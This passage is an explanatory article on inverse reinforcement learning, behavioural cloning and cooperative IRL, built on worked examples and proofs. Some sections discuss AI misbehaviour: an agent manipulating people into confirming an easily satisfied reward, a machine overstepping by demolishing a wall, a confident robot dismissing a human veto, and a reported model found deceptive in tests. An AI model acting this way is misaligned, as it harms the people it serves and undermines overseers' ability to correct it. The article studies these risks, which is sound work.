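# Learning Values by Inferring Rewards from Demonstrations, and the Cost of Computing Them

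## Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and a program searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. In IRL, a program starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense.

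Rewards are often hard to write down, which is the practical motive for inferring them from demonstrations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) contrasts chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, with cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. Nobody has an obvious formula for the reward in these tasks, but many people could show a robot how to do them. Some researchers also hope that machines could learn from demonstrations what they should value in general.

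### The walker and the mud

A walker can cross a yard to a door by two routes. The direct route takes 3 steps and goes through mud. The dry route takes 5 steps and goes around the mud. Over ten crossings, an observer sees the walker take the dry route nine times and the direct route once.

The standard model of such a situation is a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state and picks an action, and the environment moves to a next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

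| Component | Symbol | In the yard |
|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | The square the walker stands on |
| Actions | $A$ | A step in one direction |
| Dynamics | $p(s' \mid s, a)$ | A step moves the walker one square in that direction |
| Reward function | $r(s, a)$ | $-w_1$ for every step, and a further $-w_2$ for crossing the mud |
| Discount factor | $\gamma$ | 1, so that later steps count as much as earlier ones |

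The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ stand for how much the walker dislikes effort and dislikes mud. The observer does not know them. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the penalty for mud applies once per crossing and that the walker does not change route halfway.

A policy is a rule for choosing an agent's actions. It assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. Judging by the ten crossings, the walker's policy at the first square is to go around with probability 0.9.

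The return is the total reward along one run, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.9, for example, a reward that arrives ten steps from now would count for about a third of its face value. Since chance may enter through the dynamics or through the policy, what matters in planning is the expected return from a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$, which is the policy's value there:

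$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

A policy $\pi^*$ is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any starting state. In the yard, the route through the mud has a return of $-3w_1 - w_2$, and the route around it has a return of $-5w_1$. Going around is optimal when $w_2$ is at least $2w_1$, that is, when the mud is at least as bad as the two extra steps needed to avoid it. If $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$, the returns are −6 and −5, so the walker should go around every time.

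### Copying the walker

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions, and the agent that produced it is the demonstrator (many papers write "expert"). The simplest way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioural cloning does this by treating the recordings as labelled examples, where the state is the input and the demonstrator's action is the label. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in four steps. The engineer collects state-action pairs, chooses a family of policies (such as neural networks or linear models), chooses a loss that measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones, and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to minimise that loss.

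A common choice of loss comes from maximum likelihood. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives the objective in this form, with $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of demonstrations:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

The procedure picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, trace the method to Pomerleau's 1988 work on ALVINN, an early self-driving system that learned to mimic a human driver.

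Let $q$ be the copier's probability of going around at the first square. The walker went around in nine of the ten crossings, so the copier maximises $9 \log q + \log(1 - q)$, which gives $q = 0.9$. The copier learns only to go around nine times in ten at this square. It needs no model of the yard and no theory of the walker, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But $q$ would be the same whether the walker hates mud or enjoys the longer walk, and the copier can't use it to choose a route in a yard where the door has moved.

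### Inferring the walker's reward

IRL starts from the same recordings but infers a reward function. In the usual formulation, as in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), the inputs are a set of demonstrations and a Markov decision process with states, actions, dynamics and a discount factor, but no reward function. The goal is to find a reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal. A reward function that meets this condition, or nearly meets it, rationalises the demonstrations.

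MDP\R is shorthand for a decision process without its reward. Some problems fit this form well, such as text generation by a language model, which Sun and van der Schaar describe this way. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the dynamics append that token to the text. All of these are known exactly, and only the reward, which depends on what makes a text good, is unknown.

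Searching over all possible reward functions is hopeless in a problem of any size, so a researcher normally restricts the form. The classic restriction is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is some measurable aspect of a state and action:

$$r(s, a) = w_1 \phi_1(s, a) + w_2 \phi_2(s, a) + \dots$$

The walker's reward has this form. The features are steps taken and mud crossed, both with a minus sign, and the unknowns are $w_1$ and $w_2$. One common approach is to look for weights whose resulting policy matches the demonstrator's average feature totals. Over the ten crossings the walker averages 4.8 steps and 0.1 mud crossings, so the reward learner searches for weights that would lead an agent to the same averages.

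The single muddy crossing is a problem because an agent that strictly maximises its return goes around every time or never, unless the two routes tie exactly. Rawat and Rust note that, in general, an optimal policy always picks the same action in a given state unless there is a tie, whereas almost any policy estimated from data is a mixture. Economists deal with this by assuming that the walker always chooses the best route but knows something the observer does not, such as being late that day or wearing boots. Machine learning papers more often add a bonus for randomness to the agent's objective. Under standard assumptions about the hidden factors, both approaches lead to the same formula, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but not certain. The assumption that agents choose this way is called noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality.

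Applied to the yard, with rewards in units of the noise, the formula makes the log of the odds equal to the difference between the two returns:

$$\log \frac{0.9}{0.1} = (-5w_1) - (-3w_1 - w_2) = w_2 - 2w_1$$

The left side is about 2.2, so the reward learner infers that the penalty for crossing the mud is about 2.2 units larger than the penalty for the two steps it saves, though many pairs of weights satisfy that equation. The goal is to recover the pair itself. With both weights, the learner could compute the best route in a yard where the detour takes 9 steps, or where the mud has dried, by solving the new problem from scratch. The copier can't do this because it has learned only the walker's habit in the original yard.

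Gammelli and colleagues make the same contrast with a robot that has to drive across a city quickly. A robot trained by cloning might learn to turn right at a particular junction because the expert did, and then have no basis for choosing a turn at a junction the expert never visited. A robot trained by IRL might learn that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and look for such roads elsewhere. This is a textbook illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes that the learner has found the right features.

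IRL also requires more than cloning does. Its basic form needs the dynamics, or at least a simulator or real environment to try actions in, and most methods must find the best policy again for each reward function they consider. Sun and van der Schaar list an "offline" variant for cases where the dynamics are unknown and the learner cannot interact with the environment. They regard it as considerably harder because the learner cannot explore what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently.

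Papers use "imitation learning" inconsistently. Gammelli and colleagues use it for both cloning and IRL, while Rawat and Rust use it only for copying and contrast it with IRL.

### Where the problem came from

Several fields have studied this problem, and the name "inverse reinforcement learning" comes from the most recent of them. In control engineering, work on it dates back to Kalman, who in 1964 studied the inverse problem for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Engineers still call this work inverse optimal control.

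Economists came to the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour through the study of choice. In 1973 McFadden worked out how to estimate preferences from one-off decisions, and in 1987 Rust extended the approach to sequences of decisions in which each choice affects later ones. This is a form of structural estimation, in which the economist infers the preferences and beliefs that produced the behaviour. Reduced-form work only summarises the behaviour. Rawat and Rust liken this difference to the one between IRL and imitation.

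Danish car tax is an example. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and it has varied so little that past data cannot show how drivers would respond to a much lower one. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute the effects of other taxes. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

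In computer science the problem dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998), a three-page paper at a conference on learning theory. Russell asked how to determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Rawat and Rust describe the economic and machine-learning work as having independent origins, which is fair for the methods, but Russell did cite a 1994 paper by Rust on whether people behave as the theory of optimal planning predicts, alongside studies of foraging bees and horses' gaits.

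Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for inferring a reward function. Two of them assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's entire policy. The first handles a finite list of states with a separate reward for each, and the second handles very large or infinite state spaces by using a weighted sum of features as the reward. The third works from a finite set of recorded runs, which is the realistic case and the walker's. Ng and Russell intended the algorithms for apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert, and for finding out what a natural system such as an animal is optimising. Neither use is quite the same as teaching a machine what goals it should have.

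### Value learning

That further use is value learning, in which a machine learns what it should pursue from evidence about people, instead of someone writing it down. IRL is an obvious candidate because human behaviour is plentiful and a machine can pursue a reward function. How good the inferred function has to be depends on what the machine will do with it, so *Value Learning*, an online sequence of essays on AI alignment, separates an ambitious version of the idea from a narrow one.

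Ambitious value learning seeks a utility function that would be safe to optimise without limit. A utility function scores whole histories of the world, and a reward function that can depend on the history would serve equally well here. The opening essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes the aim as using human behaviour to learn an explicit function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system better than people at maximising it would make the world better for them than they could themselves. Much of IRL aims only to imitate, so the best possible result is a machine that matches the demonstrator.

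The essay presents this only as a way to define the behaviour that people would want from an AI system, and sets aside whether anyone could compute that behaviour. It assumes unlimited computing power and data, so that researchers could even place a person in any simulated world, with false memories of a life so far, and watch what the person does. These assumptions remove several difficulties that a real system would face, including the danger of acting on the learned function before the learning has finished.

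Narrow value learning requires only enough knowledge of what people want to help them in one domain. A robot that guides the walker across the yard could do well with decent estimates of $w_1$ and $w_2$. If they are somewhat off, the walker gets muddy shoes or a slightly longer walk, and someone can correct the estimates. A machine with the power to rearrange the neighbourhood, using the same estimates, might knock down the neighbour's wall to save a step, because the walker never had occasion to show any regard for the wall and the reward function has no term for it.

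## The view that values should be learned as a reward function

People who favour learning values as rewards usually begin with how compactly a reward function describes a task. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward function, in contrast to the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The walker's reward consists of two weights, which still work when the yard changes, whereas the walker's policy needs an entry for every square.

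Abbeel and Ng (2004) turned this idea into a working method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating example was driving, another task whose reward is hard to write down. They remarked that the "true" reward might be personal happiness, which is very hard to express as a function of the positions of cars.

They also described Ng and Russell's claim as a presupposition that the whole field of reinforcement learning rests on, so it needs some independent support. One of their experiments provides a little. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 squares into 64 blocks and put rewards in roughly a tenth of the blocks. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. A table of actions for this grid needs 16,384 entries, while a reward function needs 64. The reward learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations,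 far fewer than the copying methods needed. The simplest copying method repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert and moved at random everywhere else.

The comparison favoured the reward learner, which received the 64 blocks as ready-made features and could solve the grid exactly because it was given the dynamics. The simplest copier could not generalise from one square to the next, whereas a neural network could have.

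The need for good features is a more lasting problem. *Data for IRL*, a summary of a research project on what reward learners need to observe, describes an agent that fetches a key from one corner and then opens a chest in another. If the recorded states leave out whether the agent is holding the key, a standard IRL method infers that there must be some reward along the path itself. The post also argues that people apply values differently in different contexts. Safety means something different in a debate about nuclear disarmament than in one about Covid-19 measures, so a reward function learned from one debate may give wrong results in the other. A reward function is short and portable only if someone has chosen its features well, and only experiments on transfer can show how often that happens.

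### What the apprenticeship guarantee covers

Abbeel and Ng proved that their method performs nearly as well as the demonstrator even if it never finds the demonstrator's reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum, $r(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, of known features between 0 and 1, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Without a cap on the weights, multiplying every reward by a million could turn a small difference in behaviour into a large difference in return.

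The proof uses a policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \phi(s_t)\right]$$

Since the weights are constants, they come out of the sum, and the policy's expected return is simply $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Now suppose that the learner finds a policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$. Then

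$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; 1 \cdot \epsilon$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second holds because a vector's length is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which here is no more than 1.

In the yard, a machine that goes around the mud 88% of the time averages 4.76 steps and 0.12 mud crossings. The walker averages 4.8 steps and 0.1 crossings, so the distance between the two pairs of averages is about 0.045. If the weights are capped, the machine's return is within 0.045 of the walker's, whether the walker hates mud, likes it or doesn't care.

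To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms it by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds that policy to its list, and finds new weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin. It repeats these steps until the margin is at most $\epsilon$. Some random mixture of the listed policies then has feature expectations within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's.

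Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always ends, and they bounded the number of demonstrations it needs. With $k$ features and a permitted failure probability of $\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For the grid, with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound calls for about 100,000 demonstrations to give 95% confidence of losing no more than a tenth of the largest possible return. The experiment needed only a few demonstrations, so the bound is extremely loose.

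The guarantee covers only performance in the environment where the demonstrations took place, which is a problem for value learning. Abbeel and Ng state that it doesn't ensure the weights are right, and their driving experiment shows how far off they can be. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style. Most of the weights make sense. For example, collisions got a weight of about −0.08 when the driver avoided them and 0.23 when the driver was trying to hit as many cars as possible.

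In another style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other traffic. The algorithm gave the left lane a weight of −0.28, the right lane −0.51 and driving off the road about −0.01. If these weights were the driver's values, the driver would rather drive on the grass than in either neighbouring lane. But the driver spent the whole two minutes in the middle lane and showed no such preference. The error was harmless on that road because the middle lane was always open, but a car that maximised these weights would probably leave the road if someone closed the middle lane.

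The essay *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the method with a proposal for training machines to imitate people, and treats the inferred "reward function" as a classifier. One part of the algorithm looks for a test that distinguishes the demonstrator from every policy found so far, and another looks for a policy that passes the test. This reading seems mathematically right to me, and it makes the method a sophisticated form of copying that happens to use rewards.

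### Doing better than the demonstrator

A machine that has the reward function can also search for better behaviour than the demonstrator's. *Inverse RL* (Toussaint, 2024), a set of lecture slides from the Technical University of Berlin, lists this among the method's benefits.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah, then a doctoral student working with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, pointed out that assuming people act optimally limits how well a machine can perform. Under this assumption, the learner infers a reward function for which people's behaviour is already the best available, so a machine that maximises this reward in the same circumstances performs only as well as they did.

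The learner can avoid this problem by assuming that people sometimes make mistakes. Under noisy rationality, the walker made a mistake by crossing the mud on one trip in ten and lost about 2.2 units of reward each time, so a machine that always goes around would earn about 0.22 units more per trip on average than the walker. That gain is real only if crossing was a mistake. If the walker was late that day, crossing was the right choice and the machine would be wrong to correct it, so the argument needs a sound model of human error.

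A machine can also do better because it has more options than the person. It might carry planks and lay a bridge over the mud. The walker never demonstrates this, but the machine needs only the two weights to work out whether the bridge is worth the effort. This version of the argument is more convincing because it doesn't require the machine to identify mistakes in the person's choices.

### Fetching the coffee

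Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that once a machine has inferred a person's reward, it should help the person obtain it rather than pursue it for itself. For example, a robot could use IRL to infer from people's behaviour in the morning that they want coffee. It should then fetch coffee for them rather than want coffee itself.

The example counts against copying, since a robot that copied a coffee drinker would pick up the cup and drink. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) makes the more general point that two agents that cooperate well may have to do entirely different tasks. A defender of copying could reply that the robot should copy a waiter, which is a fair answer if there are recordings of waiters at work.

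Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, use the example to criticise IRL itself. A robot that infers a person's reward function and adopts it as its own makes the same mistake as the copier. They propose giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximise the person's reward, which it pursues better as it learns what that reward is.

They find a second flaw in ordinary IRL, which assumes that the demonstrator does the task as if no robot were there. Making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make coffee. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

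### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is their attempt to fix both flaws. It is a game between a person and a robot, with a reward function $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ that depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$, which represents what the person cares about. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the person sees its value. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The rules don't specify any teaching or learning, but both can increase the reward, because it depends on $\theta$, which only the person knows.

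Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. A person who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. The robot takes this as expert behaviour and concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. A person who understood the robot would make one of each, giving up 0.02 to gain 4.1.

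If the person makes two staples and the robot then makes 90 more, the total is worth $92(1 - \theta)$. If the person makes one of each and the robot then makes 50 of each, the total is worth 51. These are equal when $\theta$ is 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the person should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas someone acting alone would have reason to do so only at exactly 0.5. Expert behaviour is therefore not always the best way to teach a robot that assumes its teacher is an expert, and designers should expect experienced users to depart from it.

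The same researchers tested this in simulation, on a grid where a robot watched one demonstration and then had to collect reward from a random starting point. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one visited both areas of high reward, even though it earned less that way. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that watched the instructive demonstrator lost significantly less reward. Robots learned best when they expected a moderately noisy demonstrator. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share a best path. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment shows that good teaching helps but not whether people would teach this way.

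CIRL takes a lot of computation to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the game to a planning problem for a single agent with a hidden state, where the robot needs to track only the current situation and its probabilities for $\theta$. But solving this problem still requires working out what the person would do under every possible $\theta$. With 3 human actions and 10 possible reward functions, that makes $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information, and also dropped the assumption that the person is rational. A harder problem is that the optimal solution requires both players to follow a jointly planned strategy, and the person can't be programmed to follow it.

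### Uncertainty as a reason to ask and defer

The robot in CIRL has a reason to ask questions because it holds a probability distribution over reward functions. In the office supplies example, before the person has made anything, the robot's best choice if every $\theta$ is equally likely is to make 50 of each, for a reward of 50. If it could first learn $\theta$ exactly, its average reward would be about 67.8. A question that revealed $\theta$ would therefore be worth asking if asking it reduced the reward by less than 17.8. A robot that was already certain of $\theta$ would gain nothing by asking, even if it was wrong.

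Similar arithmetic applies to asking permission. Let $U$ be the value to the person of an action the robot is considering. Acting at once yields $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average, and doing nothing yields 0. If the robot proposes the action, and the person knows $U$ and allows it only when $U$ is positive, the robot can expect $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, which is at least as high as either of these. Suppose a shortcut through a flowerbed has a 90% chance of being worth 2 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once yields 0.8 on average and asking first yields 1.8, so the robot does better by asking even though it expects the shortcut to be a good idea.

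*Human Compatible*, expanding.mind's online outline of Russell's 2019 book, gives uncertainty as the remedy for badly specified objectives, because machines that are unsure what people prefer will ask permission and accept correction. But this argument assumes that the person can judge the action, and the benefit of deferring shrinks as the robot grows more confident. A robot certain of a wrong reward function would treat a veto as the person's mistake.

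Researchers also disagree about whether such a machine would manipulate the people it learns from. Stuart_Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, worried that a CIRL agent able to predict and influence people could make them confirm whichever reward function was easiest to satisfy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that this would not happen if the agent's model treats preferences as fixed before it acts and treats what people say as evidence about those preferences, because the agent would learn nothing from a statement it knew it had forced.

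Another commenter, jessicata, described a case where a machine assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. Giving the drug is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't, so its expected value is −1. The machine also expects the person's later answer to be equally informative whether or not it gives the drug, so it has no reason to give it. Armstrong answered that a machine that assumes people are perfectly rational could still go wrong. If someone asks for heroin after a forced dose, such a machine would conclude that they liked being forced to take it. Christiano's reply works if the machine has a sensible model of people, unlike the one in Armstrong's example, but Christiano himself called such a model very difficult to specify.

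People change their minds, so it is awkward to assume that their preferences are fixed. CIRL keeps $\theta$ constant throughout the game, but *Data for IRL* points out that nobody today would want a powerful AI that acted on the values of people in 1522. Shah considered it settled that nobody should infer a utility function by IRL and then optimise it forever. Shah thought that keeping the machine uncertain and having it check with people was a middle ground worth exploring, but that nobody yet knew how to build such a machine.

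### Russell's position in 2026

Russell now says that perfect alignment is out of reach. He said this in an interview in autumn 2026, after OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. Russell said of that decision, "I think it's about time," according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives a fuller account of the interview. Russell regrets having introduced the term "value alignment" in 2014, because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable.

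Russell still objects to what he calls the standard model, in which people fix an objective and the machine pursues it. That approach worked for a laboratory robot that could do little more than drive to the lift or greet a visitor, because its designers could foresee most of the consequences. Russell expects that powerful systems in the open world will give people exactly what they ask for and harm them by doing so, as happened to King Midas.

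The 2016 paper on CIRL, which Russell co-wrote, ended with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". If a machine can never know exactly what people want, it has to stay uncertain for as long as it operates, and the argument for asking people and deferring to them matters more than the prospect of recovering the true reward. Christiano had formed a related impression from an earlier conversation, though he warned that he might have misunderstood. He thought Russell wanted machines to learn how people would choose to deliberate about moral questions and then carry out that deliberation, instead of learning complicated values directly.

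In the 2026 interview, Russell also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development. He called for mandatory state certification of models before release, comparing them to passenger aircraft, which may not fly without long testing and a safety certificate.

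## The view that copying behaviour is enough

Behavioural cloning needs only recorded demonstrations and one round of supervised learning, with no simulator or planning. Improvements to supervised learning, such as larger networks or more data, also improve cloning.

Copying also avoids one danger of inferred rewards. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, the weights inferred from a driver who kept to the middle lane ranked the grass above the neighbouring lanes. A system trained to copy that driver might behave badly if someone closed the middle lane, since the demonstrations would include no such road, but nothing in its training would push it towards the grass.

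The best evidence for copying comes from language models. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model on prompts paired with good responses to make those responses as probable as possible, token by token. This is the cloning objective, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as behaviour cloning. Pretraining uses the same objective on a huge, general collection of text. As developers increased the data, computing power and model size, the models became able to do complex tasks from a few examples or none. Sun and van der Schaar ask why anyone would still need explicit reward models, then argue for using them. Developers of leading models also add reinforcement learning after the copying stages, so the success of these models shows that copying can teach a model a great deal, but not that it is enough.

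### How small mistakes compound

A copier learns from the states that the demonstrator visited, but it has to act in the states that its own actions lead to. If a machine that copies the walker steps into the flowerbed, it is on a square where the walker never stood and has to guess its next step. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

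To see why, suppose a task has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always picks the same action in a given state. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the copier picks a different action at step $t$, measured in the states the demonstrator visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the task. A developer can estimate $\epsilon$ by testing the copier on demonstrations held back from training.

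Until its first mistake, the copier is in the same states as the demonstrator would be. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the recordings guarantee nothing, and in the worst case the copier pays the full cost of 1 at step $t$ and at every later step, which makes $T - t + 1$ in all. With $J$ for expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ for the copier's policy and $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's,

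$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_E) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon T^2$$

If the error rate is the same at every step, the middle sum is $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half the final bound. A copier that errs once in a thousand steps could then incur about 5 steps' worth of extra cost in a 100-step task, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only one step. In a 1,000-step task, it could incur about 500.

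The full $\epsilon T^2$ arises when mistakes come early and are permanent. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cliff, where one wrong action at the start leaves the agent at the bottom for the rest of the task. A copier that takes this action with probability $\epsilon T$ and makes no other mistakes has an average error rate of $\epsilon$, but it loses about $T$ steps each time it falls.

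Something similar can happen when a model predicts a sequence. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item from the correct previous item but later must use its own previous output. With an error rate of one in a thousand, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100 items.

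In most tasks, a mistake is easier to recover from than a fall off a cliff. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved that if the demonstrator could recover from any single mistake with an extra loss of at most $u$, the copier's loss is at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the copier visits, and recordings of the demonstrator don't cover those. Their algorithm, DAgger, collects the missing data. The copier acts, the expert says what to do in each state it reached, and the copier is trained again with these answers added to the training data. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. It is still a form of copying, but it needs an expert to be available throughout training.

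IRL deals with the problem by letting the learner try out its policy and comparing whole runs with the demonstrator's. Swamy and colleagues proved a bound proportional to $\epsilon T$ for methods of this kind, but it can't be compared directly with the $\epsilon T^2$ bound for copying, because $\epsilon$ is measured differently in each. Suppose an agent falls off the cliff with probability $p$. A copier's measured error is $p/T$, because it chose wrongly at only one of the $T$ steps. A reward learner's measured error is about $p$, because its runs differ from the demonstrator's at every step after the fall. Both lose about $pT$, and the reward learner's advantage is that its training objective counts the full loss.

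### Costly and harmless mistakes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) shows what a copier loses by ignoring these consequences. The paper's example has three rows, and at each step the agent can move up, move down or stay in its row. The expert always stays in the centre row. The goal, which the learner doesn't know, is to stay out of the bottom row.

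The learner trains a separate policy for each time step, starting with the last, and has only the first step left. Its policies for step 3 onwards always go straight. Its policy for step 2 is flawed and moves down with probability $\epsilon T$. Suppose each step outside the bottom row earns a reward of 1, $T$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, so the step 2 policy moves down in one run out of ten.

| First action | Matches the expert? | Row after a slip at step 2 | Average loss |
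|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre row | Yes | Bottom, for the remaining 99 steps | 9.9 |
| Move up | No | Centre | 0 |

Cloning picks the first option because that option matches the expert perfectly. In general, the resulting loss is $\epsilon T(T-1)$. A learner that tries each first action and then follows its own later policies to the end loses nothing, because these trials show that moving up protects it from its own slip. The cloning objective also treats upward and downward slips at step 2 the same, although only the downward slip does harm.

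The example assumes that someone has restricted the candidate reward functions to ones that treat the top two rows alike. The expert never enters the top row, so without this restriction the demonstrations are equally consistent with a goal of staying in the centre. A learner that inferred this goal would have no reason to move up. Trying out actions shows the learner where they lead, but it needs the restriction to know which outcomes matter and that the top row is safe.

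A learner that could copy the expert perfectly would not need to guard against mistakes. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that perfect copying is often impossible in practice, because robots and people differ in what they can perceive and how they can move. A learner that can't copy perfectly must make some mistakes, and it has to interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious.

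Asking the expert for corrections doesn't fully solve the problem either. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that earlier interactive methods did not use information about the cost of actions. A method that counts only disagreements with the expert might learn to drive a car off a cliff, because the expert is easy to imitate once the car is in the air. They developed a version that takes costs into account.

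### When copying works anyway

These results describe worst cases, and the standard tests are often much easier. In their 2023 experiments on simulated walking robots, Swamy and colleagues gave every method 25 expert demonstrations, which were enough for simple cloning to match the expert even though the tasks could last 1,000 steps. To make the tests harder, they had the simulator sometimes replace the policy's chosen action with a random one, but kept the demonstrations free of these disturbances. Their reward learner did better than cloning on four of the study's five tasks, which also included mazes without random actions.

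The added disturbances favour methods that practise in the disturbed environment, but they aren't unreasonable, because people bump into real robots and floors can be slippery. Critics of copying had to change the tests before its main weakness showed, which is more awkward for their case. In their 2021 experiments, cloning had also recovered the best policy once it had enough data, although on one task a reward learner needed far fewer demonstrations.

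A theoretical reply is also that the $\epsilon T^2$ bound treats $\epsilon$ as fixed while the task gets longer. Longer demonstrations contain more labelled actions, so a copier trained on the same number of demonstrations may make fewer mistakes per step. Foster and colleagues (2024) showed that the dependence on the length of the task can then disappear.

A simple version of the argument goes as follows. A copier chooses among $N$ policies, each of which always picks the same action in a given state. One of them is the demonstrator's. The copier picks any policy that agrees with all $n$ demonstrations. A policy that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction $D$ of runs has a chance of $(1-D)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD}$, of agreeing with all of them by luck. Adding up this chance over the $N$ policies shows that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chosen policy satisfies

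$$D \;\le\; \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

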